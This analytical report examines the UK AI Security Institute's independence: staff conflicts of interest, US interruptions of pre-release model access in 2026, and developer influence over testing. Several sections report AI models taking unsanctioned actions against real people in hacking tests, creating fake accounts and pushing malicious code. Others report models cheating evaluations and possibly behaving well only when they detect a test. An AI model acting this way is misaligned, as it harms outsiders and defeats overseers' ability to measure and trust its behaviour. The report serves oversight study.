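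Clifford stayed on as interim chair until 6 November under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts of interest.

AISI could not have adopted the ban on partnerships, because it needs Anthropic's models. If one of its leaders were about to join Anthropic, AISI could keep that person away from tests of Anthropic's models, but it could hardly stop working with the company for two months. Onwurah had asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal (keeping the person out of the relevant decisions). McDonald replied without naming one.

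### Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs

British civil servants must declare shareholdings and other business interests that they could further through their official position. Their department then decides whether they should sell the shares, stay out of certain decisions or do nothing. These declarations are usually private. A freedom of information request published by DSIT described Clifford as a shareholder in Faculty and asked for his declarations, including one for a role at the AI Safety Institute. The department had already said that Clifford had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior official.

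Shares are a particular problem for people who leave developers, because they may still own shares that made up much of their pay. A tester who once worked at Anthropic could hold shares whose value depends partly on how the public sees its next model. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his Anthropic stake, but there appears to be no published rule requiring AISI's testers to do the same, and no published count of how many own such shares.

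Former officials need permission for some new jobs for up to two years after they leave, and the rules are strictest for the most senior. Junior staff generally need permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they had official dealings with the new employer. This would cover an AISI tester who joined a company whose models they had tested. The government can allow the move, impose a waiting period or ban the person from lobbying former colleagues. It has little power over former officials who ignore these conditions.

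The US rules have more legal force. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Anyone at CAISI negotiating a job with OpenAI would therefore have to stop working on OpenAI's models. Employees should also normally stay out of matters involving a company they worked for in the previous year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality.

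By law, former officials can never represent a company to the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, such as an agreement. Senior officials also generally can't lobby their old agency for a year after they leave. These laws allowed Kelly to work for Anthropic.

None of these rules deals well with a tester who hopes a developer might offer them a job one day but has not discussed it. That tester does not have to declare an interest or recuse themselves.

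### Whether developer experience helps or hinders testing

Former employees of AI developers know how a company trains and protects its models, which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, and which questions a company would prefer not to answer. They can also tell whether a developer's explanation of a failed test is plausible. An institute without them would depend more on what developers chose to tell it.

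People who leave a developer for a lower-paid government job may also be less sympathetic to the industry than those who stay. In a recruitment essay, Irving wrote that most people at AI companies mean well, but market forces constantly push them to put speed before caution. Irving had also been uneasy about working on safety inside a company, because the same work speeds up AI progress.

The opposite worry is that shared careers make testers more lenient. Friendship with former colleagues might matter, but the prospect of a future job probably matters more, since leniency could help a tester get hired but can't change their past pay. AISI told applicants for its red team that they might collaborate with teams from Anthropic and OpenAI, and those teams could later be deciding whether to hire them.

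Research on other public bodies gives some support to each side. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. AISI's position looks closer to the second case, because developers need people who can find faults in their models.

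A tester who privately reported a serious weakness might impress a developer, while one who insisted on putting it in a public report might annoy them. Testers could therefore have an incentive to be discreet as well as an incentive to be good at testing.

AISI could use its own records to investigate whether the prospect of a job at an AI company influences its testers. It would need to know who tested each model, what they reported privately, what AISI published and where the testers later worked. If testers were softer on the company that later hired them than on its rivals, that would be evidence of influence. Comparing how each tester treated different companies would be better than comparing testers with one another, because some testers are stricter than others.

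If inside knowledge helps, former OpenAI staff should find more faults in OpenAI's models, or find them faster, than equally experienced colleagues who never worked there. If they found more faults but a smaller share became public, both views would be partly right.

The results would be uncertain with so few staff and models, and an outside auditor would have to do the work because the reports are sensitive. AISI could publish simpler figures without exposing any model's weaknesses: how many testers worked for a developer in the previous two years, how many still own shares in one, and how many departing staff joined one.

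## When developers or governments withheld models

Early access to frontier models helps persuade specialists to accept AISI's pay, and it would be the hardest form of support for AISI to replace. AISI has gone without it several times since 2023. Developers caused the early gaps, but the US government was involved in most of those in 2026.

### The promise of 2023

In June 2023 Sunak told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A longer list of companies, including Meta and Microsoft, agreed at Bletchley Park that November to work with governments on testing models before and after release. These political commitments had no legal force and did not specify how early the access would come or whether it included versions without safeguards.

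In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the US institute. Because both men spoke on the record, the reasons for this shortfall are clearer than for most later ones. Neither reason involved US government pressure.

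Access improved within months. Anthropic gave the British institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and by December the British and American institutes had begun testing new models together. Joint testing probably answered part of Clegg's objection, because a developer could deal with both governments at once. By then the British institute had also hired people and built tests, which made it more useful to developers.

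Time reported in August 2025 that Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model that March. Google DeepMind had been the most forthcoming company a year earlier, so a company's past openness did not guarantee early access to later models.

### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two forms in which the company offers its most capable model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all customers. Mythos is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it.

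On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter, quoted by RUSI, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the US. Lutnick cited national security. The government and Anthropic also disagreed about a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards), which Anthropic considered narrow. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone because it could not easily separate foreign users from American ones.

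This is the best documented of the 2026 interruptions because it came in a signed letter. The wording RUSI quotes makes no exception for allied governments so, read literally, it covered AISI's testers. There appears to be no public statement on whether their work stopped.

Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, according to The Next Web, and foreign customers regained access. To end the dispute, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

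AISI was working with Anthropic's models that summer. In July its staff discovered that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during their hacking tests. *It was in the system card*, a personal blog post, reports that Anthropic had also given AISI an early copy of Claude Opus 5 and that the findings came out on 24 July. The post alone would be weak evidence, but it quotes Anthropic's published document on the model.

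### From orders to requests

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first such request before a launch. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, for CNN, reported that OpenAI had agreed. Axios and CNN each relied on one unnamed source. CNN's source said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

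OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the voluntary framework promised in President Trump's June executive order did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI was therefore following an unwritten procedure.

Two unnamed people told CNBC that by July the administration was also deciding which organisations could join the two companies' programmes for early users, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted this report with the White House's insistence that participation was voluntary. A White House official said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

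Both accounts could be accurate. No published rule required a company to seek approval, but Anthropic had just learned that the Commerce Department could take its newest products off the market with a letter. That experience will change how a company treats an official's request.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but that is true only if the gaps in access in 2024 and 2025 are excluded. ITPro claimed more narrowly that AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, though even this is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 reporting.

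The report relied on people familiar with the matter (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*), but its central claim is now well established. The Cabinet Office did not deny it. Its spokesperson instead told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week". Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

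Anthropic never explained the decision. It did not respond to ITPro and declined to comment to Politico. It came closest to an explanation in the launch announcement, where it wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

Lack of time is unlikely to be why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. The non-profit evaluator METR had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, over ten business days before release (METR, 2026). Anthropic therefore had a version it could share and about two weeks to share it. METR was testing whether the model could do AI research, so its work did not replace the hacking tests that AISI would probably have run.

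Anthropic could also have withheld the next model out of annoyance at a report that AISI published on 4 August, four weeks before the launch. The report described what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

But the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5.1 either, though it had not embarrassed Anthropic as AISI had. ENISA began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks. A rule limiting the new model to American organisations explains why neither agency got it, while a grudge against AISI explains only AISI's exclusion. Anthropic and AISI also published companion investigations of the July incident on 23 October, which would be odd if they had fallen out.

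The most likely explanation is pressure from the US government, or Anthropic's guess at what the government wanted. This fits both the line about working with the government and what Politico reported three weeks later.

### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of making sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

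People in both governments have described the request anonymously, but nobody has published a document. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not respond to either outlet.

It is unclear when the White House made the request. The senior official said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the policy was already in force in August, it would explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. But at almost the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have finished reviewing OpenAI's model sooner or worried less about it, the policy may have been newer and looser than the official suggested, or OpenAI may have gone ahead regardless. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

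It is also uncertain how many models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test them and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. It relied on a Politico story about what the White House had asked for, and neither company confirmed to Kelly that it had complied. The models had already launched, so if AISI did miss them, it lost the chance to test them before release and perhaps with safeguards off.

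### The reversal, and the models of November

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. Developers could again give AISI early access without White House objection, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and the story gave no reason for the change.

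The Cabinet Office said that month that AISI had begun testing the newest models after work with the US government, which is some corroboration. Better evidence came in November, when both companies released new flagship models.

AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the model's cyber safeguards were off. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Its system card also includes an AISI finding about misaligned behaviour, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the renewed access covered more than hacking.

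Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Their system card has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card. The review came out two days after the launch, so AISI almost certainly tested the models before release.

Access resumed, but AISI may have had less time than others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and had until 13 November to finish testing, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio reported an early problem with the model's refusals, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version during testing. AISI's hacking tests began two weeks after SecureBio received the model and ended four days before launch, which left OpenAI little time to act on the results. AISI's other teams may have received the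 model sooner.

### Who made each decision

| Interruption or change | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Little pre-release access, 2023–24 | Developers | Named executives, in interviews |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro shared late, 2025 | Google | Press report |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off, June 2026 | Commerce Department, with Anthropic extending the ban to all customers | Signed letter |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners, June 2026 | White House asked and OpenAI agreed | Unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing |
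| Mythos 5.1 withheld, September 2026 | Anthropic, probably because of Washington | Absence acknowledged, reason unexplained |
| New models held for US review, September 2026 | White House asked, and companies' compliance is unclear | Unnamed officials in both countries |
| Request dropped, October 2026 | White House | One newspaper, with indirect British support |
| Testing of November's models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Published test results and system cards |

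Responsibility for the 2026 decisions is hard to assign to one party because a company can refuse a government request. The public record shows no legal barrier to Anthropic giving Mythos 5.1 to AISI, so the company bears some responsibility for withholding it. OpenAI gave AISI a comparable model in the same period, which suggests either that Anthropic could have done the same or that the administration treated the two companies differently.

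There are reasons to think the US government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI argued that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse a request. OpenAI had no such dispute and was not subject to the export order that had shut down Anthropic's products in June.

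If the White House published its requests, or companies disclosed when they had received one, outsiders could check whether a model reached AISI late because of the U.S. government or because the developer preferred it that way. Currently, a developer that wants to avoid a test can let people assume that the government objected.

### What AISI could still do

AISI kept working throughout. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, it published tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it already had. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, AISI staff published a further investigation of Mythos 5, asking why the model had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and had created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.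 AISI (2026) describes the incident as serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

Institutes could also use a hold to prepare. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated company network on which it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and some of that work probably overlapped with the hold. The network had no planted weakness for a model to find. AISI designed it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, so the work didn't need a developer's permission.

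From 1 September, AISI's staff could buy access to Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, and attack its safeguards as a customer would. But they could not easily have measured what the model would do with its hacking safeguards off, as they were in the version that Anthropic's American partners were using.

The hold mattered more than its length suggests because Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's flagship for only 69 days, from its release on 1 September to the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If AISI got Mythos 5.1 on the day the Telegraph reported the reversal, it had already missed 40 of those days, or 58%. If it never got the model, its series of results on Anthropic's strongest models has a gap. A six-week hold would have mattered much less in 2023, when developers took longer to replace their best models.

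Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 itself and publicly reported that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. A government would want its own testers to check such a finding before launch, but in September British ministers had to rely on Anthropic's report.

### How the four views fared

Those who think Washington holds the decisive power came closest to predicting the episode. About two weeks before Politico reported the White House request, McBride predicted that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 would be followed by others. The senior official's reason, that these were American companies, was close to McBride's. The prediction has held up less well since, because the US government dropped the request within 17 days of the story, which is surprising if it has lasting reasons to keep American models from foreign testers. It is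 too early to test McBride's larger claim, that Britain should not rely on AISI beyond the next two years.

AISI's partnerships with developers explain why its access returned better than they explain why it was interrupted. Once the White House stepped aside, both companies resumed giving AISI access, though no law required it. OpenAI supplied a model without its cyber safeguards, even though AISI had publicly criticised its previous model a few weeks earlier. That is hard to explain unless developers get something they value from AISI's tests. But years of trust did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. British access depends on American consent as well as the good relationships with companies that ministers cite.

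Newton-Rex's complaint that AISI "has no teeth" was right about the basic weakness, since AISI could not require developers to provide a model. Critics have a weaker case if they expect developers to cut off testers who embarrass them. Anthropic's behaviour towards ENISA and its cooperation in October are evidence against this, but the company has been silent, so annoyance could have played some part.

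The September models also support the argument by MPs on the business committee that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access before release. A British law might not have guaranteed it either, because Anthropic might have faced a British demand for the model and an American request to withhold it in the same week.

### Robust or fragile

The arrangement could be called robust because it recovered quickly and fully. AISI tested both companies' next flagship models, and the developers published its findings in their system cards. The Next Web had suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception, and by that standard Mythos 5.1 was one.

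That standard is too easy to meet because it covers only whether access was restored, not who allowed it. AISI did nothing in October that it could repeat to get the same result. Its testing was as good in September, when the White House wanted it to wait, as in November, when the White House did not mind. British officials may have argued the case well in private, but nobody has said what changed minds in Washington, so it is unclear whether Britain could regain access again.

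According to the Telegraph, the US administration told developers that they could share models with AISI, but it did not promise that AISI would receive them. It also published no rule preventing another office from asking companies to withhold the next model. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June.

On balance the arrangement looks fragile. In about four months the US government restricted two Anthropic models, asked OpenAI to limit a third model, and asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI. Each restriction ended or eased, but each time the decision was largely the US government's. There is no public record of AISI getting a model on time despite a US objection, or of a written US commitment to let allied institutes test models alongside CAISI. Either would be stronger evidence that the arrangement is robust.

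## Whether developers shaped what the institutes tested and published

Developers gave AISI early access to their models again in November 2026, but testers with early access may not be independent. A developer might influence which topics they study, ask for changes to a draft, or cut parts of the report.

### Who picks the models and subjects

UK AISI's only general policy on choosing models to test appears to date from February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers and could not test every new release. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), staff estimate the risk that a system has harmful abilities, using indicators such as the computing power used to train it and how accessible it will be. The policy does not give developers a say in the choice, although a developer can prevent testing of an unreleased model by not offering it.

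Companies had a say in the subjects AISI tested. AISI wrote that it had set its first agenda through "engagement across industry and academia", but did not explain what the companies had asked for. The agenda covered whether AI could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, its effects on society, agents that act with little supervision, and the strength of developers' safeguards. Tests in any of these areas could produce unfavourable findings about a company's products.

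AISI's later publications were at least as critical of developers. Its blog lists an automated method for breaking the best-defended systems (February 2026), a study of whether models would sabotage safety research (April), and a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations (July). AISI has also become more willing to name companies. In its first technical results, published in May 2024, it used colours such as "Red" and "Purple" instead of the models' names. By September 2026 it was naming OpenAI's model in the headline of a critical post.

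Ministers removed one subject, bias, from the institute's work. In 2024 the institute studied bias in chatbots. In one test, its researchers described a teenager interested in French and history to a model and asked for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less so. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the posts on AISI's blog since then is mainly about bias. This is the clearest documented case of anyone removing a topic. Some developers may have welcomed the change, but there is no public sign that any asked for it.

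AISI chooses other subjects jointly with developers. It worked with Anthropic on data poisoning (planting corrupted text in a model's training data), and its research memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for joint publications. A company that co-writes a paper has a say in its wording, which is normal in research but would be a problem in an evaluation of that company's own model. The same people sometimes do both kinds of work. AISI's October 2026 investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had six authors, one of whom also worked with Anthropic staff on Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). That paper describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the collaboration does not seem to have produced flattering research.

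### The rules on drafts and redactions

AISI's 2024 policy contains its main public commitment on publishing results: "We aim to publish a select portion of our evaluation results". The policy allows restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. AISI also keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests.

The policy does not define "proprietary" or name who decides what the word covers. A narrow reading would protect details such as the design of a classifier. A broad one would let a developer treat almost anything testers learned from an unreleased model as proprietary, including the fact that the model failed a test.

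There appears to be no published rule, for AISI or CAISI, that answers these questions:

- Does the developer see a draft, and how long does it have to comment?
- Can it remove material, or only ask the institute to do so?
- Who decides if the two disagree?
- Does the institute tell readers that it removed something?

CAISI's agreements with developers might show whether developers shaped what it tested and published, but the US government has not released them. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements mentions information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" but not publication.

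The institutes and companies clearly coordinate some announcements. In September 2025 AISI let Anthropic and OpenAI publish the main account of its tests on their safeguards, so the companies decided which weaknesses to describe and how serious to make them sound.

AISI published far more under its own name in 2026, so that year is a better test of whether it would publish findings that embarrassed the companies it relied on.

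### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a system on which its staff were testing models' hacking skills. They discovered that some AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and published an account a week later, on 4 August. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models:

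| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. If the two models were equally prone to them and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with such actions only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, because agents in some later runs used what an earlier agent had left online. Most of the 19 actions came from one long episode in a single run, so they were not 19 separate failures. The figures are good evidence that Mythos 5 was worse in this test but, as AISI itself said, poor evidence of how often it would misbehave elsewhere.

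AISI found no real-world harm from any of the attempts. It still wrote that it had never before seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it published this about a company whose next model it wanted to test.

AISI also acknowledged its own mistakes, writing that its evaluation design and configuration had, "to some degree", "enabled the behaviour". Its staff had deliberately let the agents use the open internet and had switched off the developers' hacking filters, which was common practice. But they had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had no monitoring designed to catch such behaviour during a run. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

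Some tasks also had faulty instructions that forbade the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 such instructions in ten runs, and the model tried the forbidden solution in seven of them. The faulty instructions explain only part of the incident, since AISI found that the agent sometimes took unsanctioned actions even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

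The errors AISI admitted were real, and hiding them to make a stronger case against Anthropic would have made it less independent. A sceptic could still read these admissions as a favour to the developers, because they move some of the blame from the model to the test. Anthropic's response did emphasise testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the company said the incident showed the need for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

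A better reason to discount the August report as proof of independence is that AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret. Members of the public had seen some of the activity, and AISI had to notify GitHub, the software-hosting company whose platform the agents had used. But AISI chose how much to publish, and it gave figures for each model and a separate technical report when a vague apology might have satisfied the outsiders. It also searched past transcripts for similar behaviour, about 40,000 of them according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

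### Why newer models behaved better

AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October. AISI could have left the matter to Anthropic by then, so its decision to continue investigating is stronger evidence of independence than the August report.

AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

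Anthropic replayed the record of the worst run many times without real internet access and let the model continue from different points. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, while newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began it between 0% and 13% of the time. Ticong reported in September that in an earlier Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5.1 had taken severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for the older Mythos model. The rates evidently depend on the scenario, but Mythos 5.1 did much better in both sets of tests.

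The two organisations disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped. AISI noticed that the newer Anthropic models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so it could not tell whether they had become better behaved or better at spotting tests.

Suppose, for example, that a new model recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those, but attacks in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers would measure an attack rate of 5%, which would look like a large improvement on 83%. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could be 50%.

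Testers could try to separate the two explanations by counting only runs in which the model did not mention a test. That would help a little, but a model might suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests would be better, though the July incident showed the danger of making them too realistic.

AISI also could not confirm why Mythos 5 had reasoned so badly. The pattern could indicate motivated reasoning, in which the model believed whatever let it continue its task. According to Bot Mutiny, AISI said it would need training information and further experiments to confirm this. Anthropic has that information, and in August it had already named motivated reasoning as one of two likely alignment failures. AISI was free to reach its own findings, and it kept its caveat about newer models even though Anthropic published on the same day and must have known the report was coming. But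 AISI could not check some of Anthropic's explanations because it lacked information that Anthropic had.

Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and rated the incident worse than any in a set of cases it had published two weeks earlier, so the disagreement was fairly narrow. It still matters, because anyone who read only Anthropic's account would have come away with a more reassuring view of its current models.

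### Anthropic's conditions for testers

Anthropic responded to the summer's incidents by changing how outsiders could test its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and then resumed them under new conditions. Besides AISI's incident, it was responding to three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that another evaluator ran for Anthropic. It asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

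- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape from the test environment first, under close supervision
- confirm that somebody could actually solve the task
- state in the instructions what is out of bounds
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds

If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes wrong. In practice, this probably gives the company a say in whether such a test of an unreleased model goes ahead.

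Anthropic's conditions are the best documented example of a developer shaping how outsiders test its models, and they are sensible. AISI had announced similar changes of its own on 4 August, including tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. The two lists overlap heavily, so Anthropic's conditions may have changed little at AISI.

Still, AISI had allowed internet access because a skilled human attacker would have it, so a test without it may understate what a model can do. Losing that access hurts evaluators and the public, while the developer gets a lower score and less risk of another embarrassing incident. AISI might well make the same choice if it were free to decide, but it would have more reason than Anthropic to restore internet access once it had better controls.

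Pressure from Washington remains the more likely reason that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released the day after this announcement. The pause could also have taken time from AISI's work on the model.

Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models to AISI but had repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes use different tests. A common standard would spare companies duplicated work and make scores easier to compare. But it would also make the tests easier to prepare for, and AISI keeps its methods secret to prevent that.

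### Washington's direction of CAISI

Politicians changed CAISI's priorities. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said. He told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons, to compare American AI with that of adversaries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

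That last instruction is odd for a testing body because it makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it evaluates, at least when foreign governments want to regulate them. Companies could benefit without influencing CAISI's testers, because the government had already written the companies' commercial interests into CAISI's instructions.

A month later, the administration asked CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI did so when it evaluated DeepSeek's models that September. It reported that the models had weak safeguards and echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The White House chose this question, though the finding may still be correct.

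The directives seem to have influenced which results the public sees. CAISI's most detailed public evaluations since the renaming have covered Chinese models. These were evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and April 2026, and a July 2026 joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. CAISI has not published comparable reports on most of its more than 40 evaluations.

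Confidentiality offers an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open Chinese model, so a report on it breaks no confidence, while a report on an unreleased American model would expose trade secrets. But trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence once a model has been on sale for six months. In effect, American companies mostly get private feedback while their rivals get published criticism. CAISI did publish the flaws its staff found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, after OpenAI had fixed them.

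CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models carefully despite being under political direction. Its staff chose the benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before they saw any results, which left them little room to favour the American models. Political direction has affected CAISI's choice of subjects and publications much more visibly than its methods.

### Findings that never appeared and wording that changed

The government has declined to list the models AISI has tested, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports AISI never released. There appears to be no documented case of a developer stopping AISI or CAISI from publishing a finding.

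That absence is modest evidence that outright censorship is rare. Within about a week of Mythos 5.1's release, journalists learned that Anthropic had withheld it, and officials in both governments talked anonymously about the White House's request to hold models back. Many people have also left AISI since 2023, and some of them could have described a blocked report. But leaks are unlikely to reveal cases where a tester tones down a paragraph before anyone objects, and the tester may not remember doing it.

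There is no documented case of softened wording at AISI, but there is one at Anthropic. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

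Both versions were defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the public version was more reassuring than the private one, and outsiders know this only because METR read both and was allowed to discuss the difference. Nobody outside government has published a similar comparison of AISI's private and public reports.

### The terms for non-profit evaluators

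METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

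Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked METR's review or cut anything in it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified its methods after feedback, but did not change its conclusions.

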